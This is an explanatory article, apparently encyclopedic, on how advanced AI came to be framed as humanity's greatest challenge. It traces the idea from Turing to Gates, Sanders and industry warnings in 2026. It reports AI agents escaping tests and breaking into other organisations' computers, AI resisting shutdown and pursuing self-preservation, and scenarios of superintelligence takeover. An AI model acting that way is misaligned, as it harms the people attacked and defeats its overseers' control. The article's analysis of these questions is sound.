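# Framing advanced AI as an unprecedented challenge to humanity

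## What people mean when they call AI humanity's greatest challenge

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing, planning, diagnosing illness and programming computers. Technologists, commentators and politicians increasingly describe its most advanced forms as the greatest challenge humanity has faced, or as one without precedent. On 5 September 2026, on a panel at the Telluride Film Festival in Colorado, the Microsoft co-founder and philanthropist Bill Gates asked whether AI is the greatest problem humanity has ever faced and answered, "That is just a fact." The Los Angeles Times reported the remark from the festival in *AI anxiety comes to Telluride, with Bill Gates sounding the alarm*. International Business Times printed the same question and answer in *Bill Gates Says 'The Aliens Are Here,' Urges US-China Cooperation*,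 but it drew its account from other outlets, so it is only weak confirmation of the wording.

The claim that AI is humanity's greatest challenge leaves open what "greatest" measures. It could be the number of lives at risk, how hard the problem is to solve, or how soon somebody has to act. On the same panel, Gates listed five worries: jobs, biotechnology, cyberattacks, psychosocial harms, and whether people will keep control of the systems they build. Someone worried about paralegals losing their jobs could therefore have agreed with the claim for different reasons than someone worried about the survival of the species.

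### Framing

Communication scholars study statements like this as framing. They usually start from Robert Entman, who in 1993 described framing as a matter of selection and salience (Willamette University reproduces the passage in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). A writer or speaker picks out certain parts of a situation and makes them prominent, which steers the audience towards one reading of it. On his account, a speaker can use a frame to define a problem, name its causes, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A single sentence can do several of these things, though many sentences do none. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

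Gates's sentence at Telluride only defines a problem. He supplied the rest mainly in his essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (26 August 2026) and in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, published on 4 December.

Gates blames incentives more than villains. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually write off a robot immediately as a business expense, so the tax system, he argues in the essay, encourages firms to replace people. In an October interview with The Observer, which the Bulgarian outlet Vesti.bg relayed in *Бил Гейтс за ерата на AI*, he summed up the incentive as hiring the robot, firing the human and not looking back. At Telluride he added that slowing down is difficult because several developers in both the United States and China are pushing ahead at once.

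Bill Gates's moral judgement of AI is mostly about fairness. He writes that AI will be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or the worst source of injustice, and that in a democracy the companies that build it should not decide which. He was sharper with journalists: Tech Brew quotes him dismissing self-regulation for "the most dangerous tool ever invented", and he told Axios, for *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that neither American party is being thoughtful about AI.

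The proposed remedies include both limits on AI and wider use of it. Gates wants taxes on robots and on tokens (the fragments of text that AI models read and write), some jobs reserved for humans, and an international body modeled partly on nuclear inspection and aviation regulation. The December letter sets out seven steps for the first 100 days of the Congress that convenes in January 2027. According to the list in Asianet Newsable's *Bill Gates Urges US Congress to Prioritize AI Action and Safety*, two of the seven would have congressional offices and public services use more AI. Gates also said at Telluride that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down or pause it for a time, though he had written in the August essay that he did not expect such a plan to emerge.

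People can accept one part of a frame and reject another. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said that Gates was right about the problem but partly wrong about the solution. He saw sense in taxing robots that replace workers, but he likened a tax on tokens to a tax on typewriter keystrokes, as Good Morning America reported. The US senator Bernie Sanders agrees that the threat is unprecedented but differs on who is to blame. Sanders (2025), in *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?*, points to a handful of very rich men, including Gates, who are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and robotics without any democratic input.

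Someone who describes AI as an ordinary technology is also selecting aspects of it, so calling a description a frame does not mean calling it spin. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on some 370,000 newspaper articles, 1.4 million Twitter posts, and 57 interviews with AI professionals conducted in 2021 and 2023. It found people contesting frames in three debates: whether AI comes about by top-down design or emerges as developers scale systems up, whether an AI system is a passive tool or something nearer a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down. At Telluride, Gates took a side in the debate about mind by likening AI to aliens who have already landed, a foreign intelligence whose motivations people cannot understand.

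### Scale, novelty and priority

The superlative usually bundles together some claims that need separate support:

- the scale claim, that more is at stake with AI than with any other problem;
- the novelty claim, that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies and dangers, so that past experience is a poor guide;
- the priority claim, that AI should receive attention and resources before other problems.

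Any one of them can be true while the other two are false, as these invented cases show:

- Scale only: AI weapons could kill more people than any other danger, but they resemble nuclear arms closely enough for the old kind of treaty to work, and governments have already signed and funded the treaties.
- Novelty only: thinking machines turn out to be like nothing before them, and the worst they do is put some translators out of work while malaria goes on killing children.
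- Priority only: AI matters about as much as the railways did, and climate change matters more, but legislators are writing the AI rules this year and will not reopen them for decades.

Even if AI is the largest challenge humanity faces, it should come first only if effort on it now would achieve more than the same effort elsewhere. Arguing that the challenge is large because AI is a new kind of thing also requires assuming that this new kind of thing is unusually dangerous. Speakers often leave these premises unstated, and much of the disagreement about AI is about them.

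The Telluride remark is most naturally read as a claim about scale, while the August essay makes a claim about priority. In the essay, Gates says the world's top priority should be to work out how to use AI to make the world fairer, how to keep it from widening the gap between rich and poor, and how to protect people who lose their livelihoods or their sense of control, and then to act on the answers. This priority doesn't depend on AI threatening anyone's survival. In December he told Congress to make AI its highest priority and said the stakes could not be higher, making both claims at once. His conduct is a little more measured than his wording. According to the Los Angeles Times, he now feels compelled to devote some of the political influence he has long used for malnutrition, polio and malaria to AI as well.

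The December letter also contains the novelty claim in its strongest form. Gates rejects as "totally misleading" the analogy that AI will change society as personal computers and the internet did, thoroughly but not radically or quickly. His two main reasons are that AI can substitute for human thinking and that it can spread faster. When Americans moved from farms to offices, the change took generations and created new jobs that needed human cognition, and he doesn't expect AI to create a similar supply of jobs. Personal computers spread only after programmers had written the software, prices had fallen and people had learned to use the machines. AI, according to the summary of the letter in Exame's *A IA é a primeira tecnologia capaz de pensar* (2026), runs on devices people already own and takes instructions in ordinary language. Only the ability to substitute for human thinking would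 make AI different in kind. Faster adoption is a difference of degree, and is partly due to the earlier spread of computers and phones.

Gates used to see the matter differently. Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 he pointed to handheld calculators and classroom computers as earlier shocks to education and said people could learn from what had worked. *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates's 5,784-Word Warning on AI*, in the Hindustan Times, says that in an essay that same year he was as excited about AI as he had been about the PC and the internet. This year, he told the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he was stunned by a close look at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He judged it to be in a meaningful sense better than he is at the subject he knows best. His judgment is decent evidence about programming, because he knows the field well, but his view of most other work is still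 a forecast.

Gates still draws on the past. He takes nuclear inspection and aviation regulation as models for an international body. He compares possible job losses to those of the Great Depression, when American unemployment reached roughly 25 per cent in 1933, and he borrows an argument about social media to explain what AI companions might do to children. So he seems to rely on a narrower claim of novelty than the one he states. He thinks earlier technologies are a bad guide to how fast AI will spread and what will happen to jobs, but he still finds earlier institutions worth copying.

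### A danger to survival, a social upheaval, a contest between nations

Speakers also differ over what the challenge is. One version of the superlative treats AI as a danger to human survival, as AI scientists and executives did when they signed a short statement on extinction in 2023. This version comes with a vocabulary of its own:

- Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, so this year's frontier model is next year's ordinary one.
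- Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round.
- Superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.
- An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would be an appalling catastrophe, but if the survivors could rebuild, it would not be an existential one.

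The typical story combines these ideas. Frontier models take over more and more of AI research, each improvement comes faster than the last, the process produces a superintelligence, and people cannot control it. A sceptic can reject any of these steps. Gates accepts part of the story. He writes that researchers are creating models that can check their own work and improve themselves, and that there is no limit to how much better AI could get. He expects questions of control to become very serious within three to four years. At Telluride he compared today's systems with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which considers a request to shut down and then refuses.

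Existential risk is defined so broadly that two people who put a number on it can easily have quite different outcomes in mind. Joshua Oppenheimer, the film-maker who moderated the panel, read out ChatGPT's estimates for a future in which the AI race continues with little regulation. They were 5 to 10 per cent for extinction or permanent loss of control, and 25 to 40 per cent for "persistent dystopian outcomes". A chatbot's estimates are not evidence of what will happen, but these separate two outcomes that the term can cover, since a dystopia that never ended would also count as an existential catastrophe.

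In a second version, AI is a social upheaval that affects nearly everyone and harms many. Most of what Gates wrote in August fits this version. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) highlights vanishing jobs, criminals with new powers, and children who never learn to deal with other people. Gates also discusses bioterrorism, the one risk on his list that could become a threat to survival. Sanders combines the two versions in one article, warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade and that a superintelligent AI could take control of the planet from humans. So far, the evidence for the upheaval is mostly about the future. In the December letter, Gates concedes that the effect on jobs is still small relative to the whole labour market, but argues that by the time it is large, it will be too late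 for Congress to act.

In the remaining version, the challenge is to develop AI before a rival country does. Gates rejects this view. He told The Observer that on several of these issues the United States and China will have to see a challenge to all of humanity rather than a race between them, and he argued at Telluride that China does not want cyberattacks, biological attacks or loss of control either. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, is more doubtful. In comments carried by International Business Times, he said that China worries mainly about falling further behind the United States. He recalled a 2024 meeting to which the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about export controls on chips.

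Two leaders could sincerely call AI the greatest challenge of the age and still have reason to pursue opposite policies. A government has reason to speed up AI development if it fears losing a race, but to slow down if it fears losing control of the technology.

### Four views of the claim

Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which Gilardi and co-authors proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, effective accelerationism (roughly, the call to build AI faster), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. The positions people take on whether AI is humanity's greatest challenge are similar to these narratives but not identical.

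- Some hold that AI is unlike anything before it and that most people still underrate it, as Gates does when he calls himself "stunned at the lack of societal awareness" in Open Magazine's *Bill Gates warns AI race is crossing dangerous limits* (2026).
- The normal-technology view, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put forward, is that AI is transformative in the way electricity was and that societies can govern it as they govern other such technologies.
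- Other critics argue that talk of unprecedented danger serves the companies that sell AI, and they add the distraction claim, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI does now.
- A fourth group sees the alarm itself as the greater danger; CTV News expected Gates's essay to meet pushback from many in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration, who blame "doomer" attitudes for giving AI a bad name.

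## How the claim spread, from Turing to the end of 2026

The fear that thinking machines might take over is about as old as the electronic computer. Turing raised the possibility in a few sentences of a Manchester lecture, but more than sixty years passed before a book called the problem possibly the greatest humanity has faced. That claim reached the floor of the US Senate twelve years later.

### The texts, 1951 to 2017

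Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, gave a lecture in about 1951 titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. Assuming for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, he said they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and mentioned Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants had destroyed their machines to prevent this. These brief remarks came at the end of a talk mostly about how a machine might learn. In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, he said that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

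Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), took up the subject in a 1960 article in *Science*. He wrote that a machine may work too fast for anyone to step in, so its users had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. One of his illustrations was the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to fetching water and can't make it stop. The article was more about objectives that people supply, although Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, sums up Wiener's warning as one about machines that pursue their own objectives and that nobody can stop.

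I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, explained why the change might be sudden. His article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) starts from a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", an early version of the idea now called recursive self-improvement.

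Good's article was not mainly a warning, and it opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would do so by the end of the twentieth century. He added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), by 1998 Good suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival", a change that would not affect his argument about machines designing machines.

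For decades the argument circulated mostly among science-fiction writers, futurists and, from the 1990s, members of internet mailing lists. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, brought it to a general readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). He answered the common objection that such a clever machine would be wise enough to behave well by arguing that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He also argued that machines with very different goals would have reason to pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, so a superintelligence could be deadly without malice or malfunction.

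In his preface, Bostrom calls the prospect of superintelligence "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced", and adds that it is probably the last one. Gates said much the same at Telluride, but without the qualifier "quite possibly".

Two celebrities took up the subject that same year. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in *The Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In December he told the BBC that full AI could spell the end of the human race. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August, calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that it was probably "our biggest existential threat". Musk's recommendation documents his debt to Bostrom, but Hawking's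 first warning appeared about two months before the book, so its publication cannot explain that warning. Neither man added much to the argument, but both were far better known than Bostrom.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California, where researchers drew up 23 principles for AI. *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017) discusses one of them, the "importance principle", which states that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and that people should plan for it with care and resources to match.

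The principle mentions change, not danger, so optimists could accept it too. Guruduth Banavar of IBM told Conn that he strongly believed it, because AI working with people would help to solve problems in health, education and the environment. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy believed it because he thought it impossible to over-prepare for human-level AI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected that the principle would be true of any society-changing technology, including the steam engine and, in some sense, fire. His objection is compatible with the claim that AI could bring profound change, but it removes any suggestion that AI is a special case. The principle's generality also explains why so many people could agree with it, since nobody had to say how much care and money would be enough.

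### One sentence and its signatories

In May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, made agreement easier still by publishing a statement of just 22 words. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Veiga counts more than 350 researchers and executives among them, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI.

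The sentence puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, not above them. It deliberately contains no argument, date or policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told *The New York Times* that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. Two months earlier, FLI had published a longer letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Musk signed that letter. Altman and Amodei did not, but they were willing to sign the single sentence, which called for no specific action.

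Politicians could also quote the statement in full. On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament and called for a global panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in October, ahead of the AI safety summit he was hosting, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk at the time. Both attributed the words to experts.

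The effect on policy is harder to establish. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that talk of extinction displaced talk of discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that in one speech von der Leyen praised the voluntary rules of American companies seconds after quoting the statement, and that some months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The link between the statement and that push is inferred from timing, and the EU did pass the act in 2024. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed a story that worked than secretly agreed on one.

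He also says, not quite correctly, that official documents from before 2023, such as American ones from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI. The Obama White House's report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described Good's intelligence explosion, with human extinction as its worst outcome, and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little influence on current policy. After May 2023, some heads of government voiced these concerns themselves.

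### Communities and their funders

Over the previous two decades, two overlapping communities had built the organisations that did much of the work of drafting such statements, collecting signatures and contacting newspapers.

The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a web forum about how to reason better, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He originally wanted to build a superintelligence but later concluded that one would probably kill everybody, a change of mind much like Good's.

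Effective altruists try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* summarises their argument that even a low probability of AI one day wiping out humanity deserves a great deal of attention and funding today. Rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford knew many effective altruists socially and pressed this argument on them.

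Freethink names three main funders: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was convicted of fraud after it collapsed. The article credits the three with funding hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. It also reports that FLI received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021.

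The article is hostile to both movements, but their members tell a similar story with pride. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in November 2024 that ideas from the site had clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. His examples include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who credits Yudkowsky for his decision to work on general AI, and a substantial part of Anthropic's leadership, who read the site or write for it. Habryka has some reason to exaggerate his own forum's reach. If he is roughly right, the ideas that spread alarm about AI also led people to build it. Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX, who funded the warnings, were also early investors in Anthropic.

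Moskovitz's main grant-maker, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022. The center published its statement the next year, and von der Leyen read it out in Strasbourg. The grants paid for an organisation that could find signatories and gather their names on one statement, but it doesn't follow that the money bought their opinions. Hinton, who signed, left Google in spring 2023 and told reporters that he used to think machines smarter than people were decades away, but that recent models had changed his mind.

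The claim also lost favour despite the money behind it. Freethink wrote, in 2025 or later, that the mood had shifted over the past year from seeing AI as a threat to seeing it as an opportunity, and that campaigners had started to talk about national security instead of extinction. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, opened a speech at the Paris AI summit by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

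### A book and a film

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, while the claim was out of favour in Washington. Building on Bostrom's argument, they argue that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line, and so cannot choose precisely what a system will end up pursuing. A superintelligence would therefore pursue things nobody intended, and people would be in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain of disaster than Bostrom, who had described a danger that good work might avert. They expect extinction if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and want governments to stop everyone from trying. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list.

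The documentary *The AI Doc*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at Sundance in January 2026. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks people who fear AI, people who are hopeful about it, and the heads of AI companies what sort of world his child will live in. That question makes the film easy to follow for people who would never read a book about an AI's final goals.

It is unclear how many minds either work changed, since people who buy a book with that title may already agree with it. There is slightly better evidence about why the press was covering the theme well before then. A *Guardian* journalist reported in 2023 that the paper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. Ian Hogarth said his *Financial Times* essay on the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's site the day it ran. Both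 examples, collected by Freethink, are anecdotes from people describing their own successes, but they fit editors' long-held belief that bad news attracts readers.

### September 2026

The argument already had organisations and readers years before Gates spoke at Telluride on 5 September 2026. Over that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. In July, employees in the industry had also published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

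On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, he said that no other human activity posed this level of danger, and that senior people expressed fears in private which they toned down for the press.

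Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, distinguishes Coxon's argument from the headline version. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He said that researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

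The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press in *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Such figures on X usually count views, so considerably fewer people probably read the argument.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied the next day. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and added that people at the company earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A resignation is easy to put down to a grievance, but Hubinger confirmed the substance of this one while staying in his job. His estimate spread quickly, though not always under his name. Tom's Hardware put it in a headline that day, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, and by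 the following Monday Veiga was attributing a 10 per cent estimate to Coxon.

Bernie Sanders responded on Wednesday 9 September. He said that the very people building the technology admitted it could threaten the future of humanity, and that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. Its title resembles that of the July letter, though this alone does not show that he took it from there. He wanted companies to raise their models' capabilities more slowly, not to stop, so that safety research could catch up. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed steps: outside evaluators with the access of employees, coordination among AI companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement that includes China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

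His main example was also less drastic than Coxon's. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) quotes him as fearing that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a catastrophe would be recoverable, but readers who saw both warnings in the same week could easily have taken them for a single warning about extinction.

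Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the outside auditors on Sunday but also wanted AI's benefits to spread faster, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Others asked what Anthropic stood to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

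President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development on Sunday 13 September, while accepting that some regulation was necessary. On Monday, as Grech quotes him, he called the whole idea a "sick conspiracy". His denunciation also publicized the idea, and it obliged the press to explain what he was denouncing. The Associated Press published its guide to the debate that day. On Tuesday the American public broadcaster NPR carried *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), and introduced it by noting that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week.

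It is less clear whether the public's fears had surged or only the coverage had. In December, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cited a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A single poll does not show how many of them thought so before Coxon resigned.

On 23 September two chief executives, Altman and Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council. The Council had also discussed AI in July 2023, when another of Anthropic's co-founders spoke.

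### What the summer's incidents contributed

The insiders explained how the incidents had influenced them. Coxon called the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a warning shot, and said it had made agreements on pace between American laboratories more viable. Amodei cited two warning signs, the same attack and early indications that AI was improving itself. He also said the situation had changed since 2023, when FLI asked for its pause, because models then could not act as agents in any coherent way and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks.

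Amodei had issued grave warnings before the summer. In January he published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he said that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Quartz). *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September he could point to incidents that had already happened, and his rivals publicly agreed with him within hours. The incidents may not be the only reason for the difference, because the models had also improved in between and Coxon had just drawn an enormous audience.

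Only the timing suggests that the break-ins swayed the general public, and it fits poorly. The two companies disclosed the break-ins in July, which caused a stir, but the larger reaction came more than a month later, after Coxon resigned. So the break-ins were probably not enough by themselves. They may have made Coxon easier to believe, since anyone who doubted him could look up what the agents had done, but we can't tell from that week's press coverage how much this mattered compared with the appeal of a young man giving up his job. Some leaders had also spoken up before Coxon resigned, including the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, who warned in July of the need to keep AI from evading human control.

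### From Meta to the Senate floor

On 22 November the warning came from Meta, which had been more reluctant to give it. Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what humanity did over the next year would greatly affect the future. He was responding to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he had worked with the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

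Wang's argument is Good's with a new first step. He argued that if AI can help settle the Riemann hypothesis, it has enough intelligence and lacks only know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Because he considers AI research much less intellectually demanding, he concluded that AI could soon automate its own improvement, and that people would struggle to control the process if nobody limited it. The first step depends on a proof that Common Dreams described as unverified on 23 November. On the same day, ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that the problem had been solved.

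Lichtenberg (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, highlighted Wang's remark that the atomic bomb was "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. Nuclear weapons appear at nearly every stage of this history, usually as a measure of danger. Musk used them this way in 2014, as did the Center for AI Safety in 2023. Wang was instead comparing intellectual difficulty, which a reader skimming the headlines could miss.

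Wang conceded that leaders of other laboratories had already said much of this, but he added that the path is not inevitable and called the belief that it is "lazy thinking". Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, broadly agreed but pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. In a follow-up post, reproduced in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months and Mark Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers.

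On the day of Wang's first post, Sanders also called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, though the scientist he cited was Hinton, according to Common Dreams. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on Monday 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described the delay as a decision to halt development of the company's most advanced models.

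On Wednesday 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. In a post that day he called it "an unprecedented threat to our economy, our society and the future of humanity". Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he said he was no expert and asked Congress to listen to the experts, quoting Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Musk. All but Musk had signed the 2023 statement, and Musk had been warning about AI since 2014. Common Dreams reports that in an earlier letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, Sanders had quoted their companies' own safety commitments and told them to keep their word.

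By the time the claim reached Sanders, it was being stated more strongly. He wrote that the creators of AI "are saying that this technology has a significant chance of eliminating our species". Some of them are, but the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, called the likelihood of losing control "unusually ambiguous", and Veiga found no consensus on how likely any such catastrophe is.

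Sanders had already used the word "unprecedented" in an article for *The Guardian*, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, so he did not get it from Coxon or the agents. In the article he complained that Congress, the media and the public hardly discussed the subject. On 25 February 2026 he told the Senate that the world was at the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). His emphasis, however, seems to have changed. His office's report of October 2025 was about jobs, and the *Guardian* article listed the economy first and a takeover by machines last. By December he was building a political playbook centred on human survival, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026).

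Sanders also had an electoral reason to press on. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November, and voters had passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres. He told the Senate that this was an unmistakable message. But people also object to data centres because of electricity bills, water and noise, so the local votes may not have been about extinction.

The declaration had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare a national emergency, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when his side will decide which bills get a vote.

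By then some people were reading AI into news that did not mention it. A columnist for the Irish site TechCentral.ie was puzzled when the British authorities advised citizens to store bottled water and tins of beans, and when the country's financial regulator suggested opening a second bank account. Then "it clicked", he wrote, that they were talking about AI. He based this only on the run of warnings in late November and early December. He himself has seen no convincing evidence that a superintelligence will wipe out life on earth.

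## The view that AI is unlike anything before and still underrated

Sanders told the Senate to listen to the experts, and Gates told Congress that the stakes could not be higher, but three organisations give the reasoning most fully. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expresses the most alarm. Qureshi (2026) wrote *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI.

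The last two are not independent. William MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours, which says that it relies partly on Forethought's advice.

### The argument in five steps

1. AI systems that can do most mental work may arrive soon. Qureshi calls such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) and thinks it plausible, though far from guaranteed, within a decade.
2. Those systems could speed up their own development. This is Good's intelligence explosion, with a company setting a huge number of copies of its AGI to work on the next model.
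3. Change would then outrun institutions, because parliaments, courts and treaty conferences would still move at the speed of the people in them.
4. Some outcomes could not be reversed. Nobody recovers from extinction, and people might never get rid of a dictatorship that no longer needed human soldiers or officials.
5. AI therefore outranks other problems. A great deal is at stake, there may be little time and few people are working on it, so an extra person can do more good here than elsewhere.

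The first four steps support the scale claim, and the fifth turns it into a priority claim. The novelty claim enters at the first step, and people mean different things by it. Qureshi, like Gates, is concerned with labour. Cash machines did not put all bank tellers out of work, because the tellers could move to other tasks. She asks readers to imagine a cash machine that also managed the bank's computers, contributed to its strategy and advised its customers, all more cheaply than the staff did. It is unclear what tasks the staff could then move to. MIRI is more concerned with control, because a superintelligence, unlike an ordinary weapon, could act as an adversary of its own builders.

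But Qureshi thinks there would be reason for concern even if AI weren't unprecedented. The steam engine was a general-purpose technology, and the industry that followed it brought climate change and helped make nuclear weapons possible. AI could do as much damage without being a new kind of technology.

### A century in ten years

Most of the arithmetic behind the second and third steps comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run each year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI copies to grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. This difference has little effect on the growth of total research while AI does a tiny share of it, but once AI does as much as people do, the total would grow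 at close to the AI rate.

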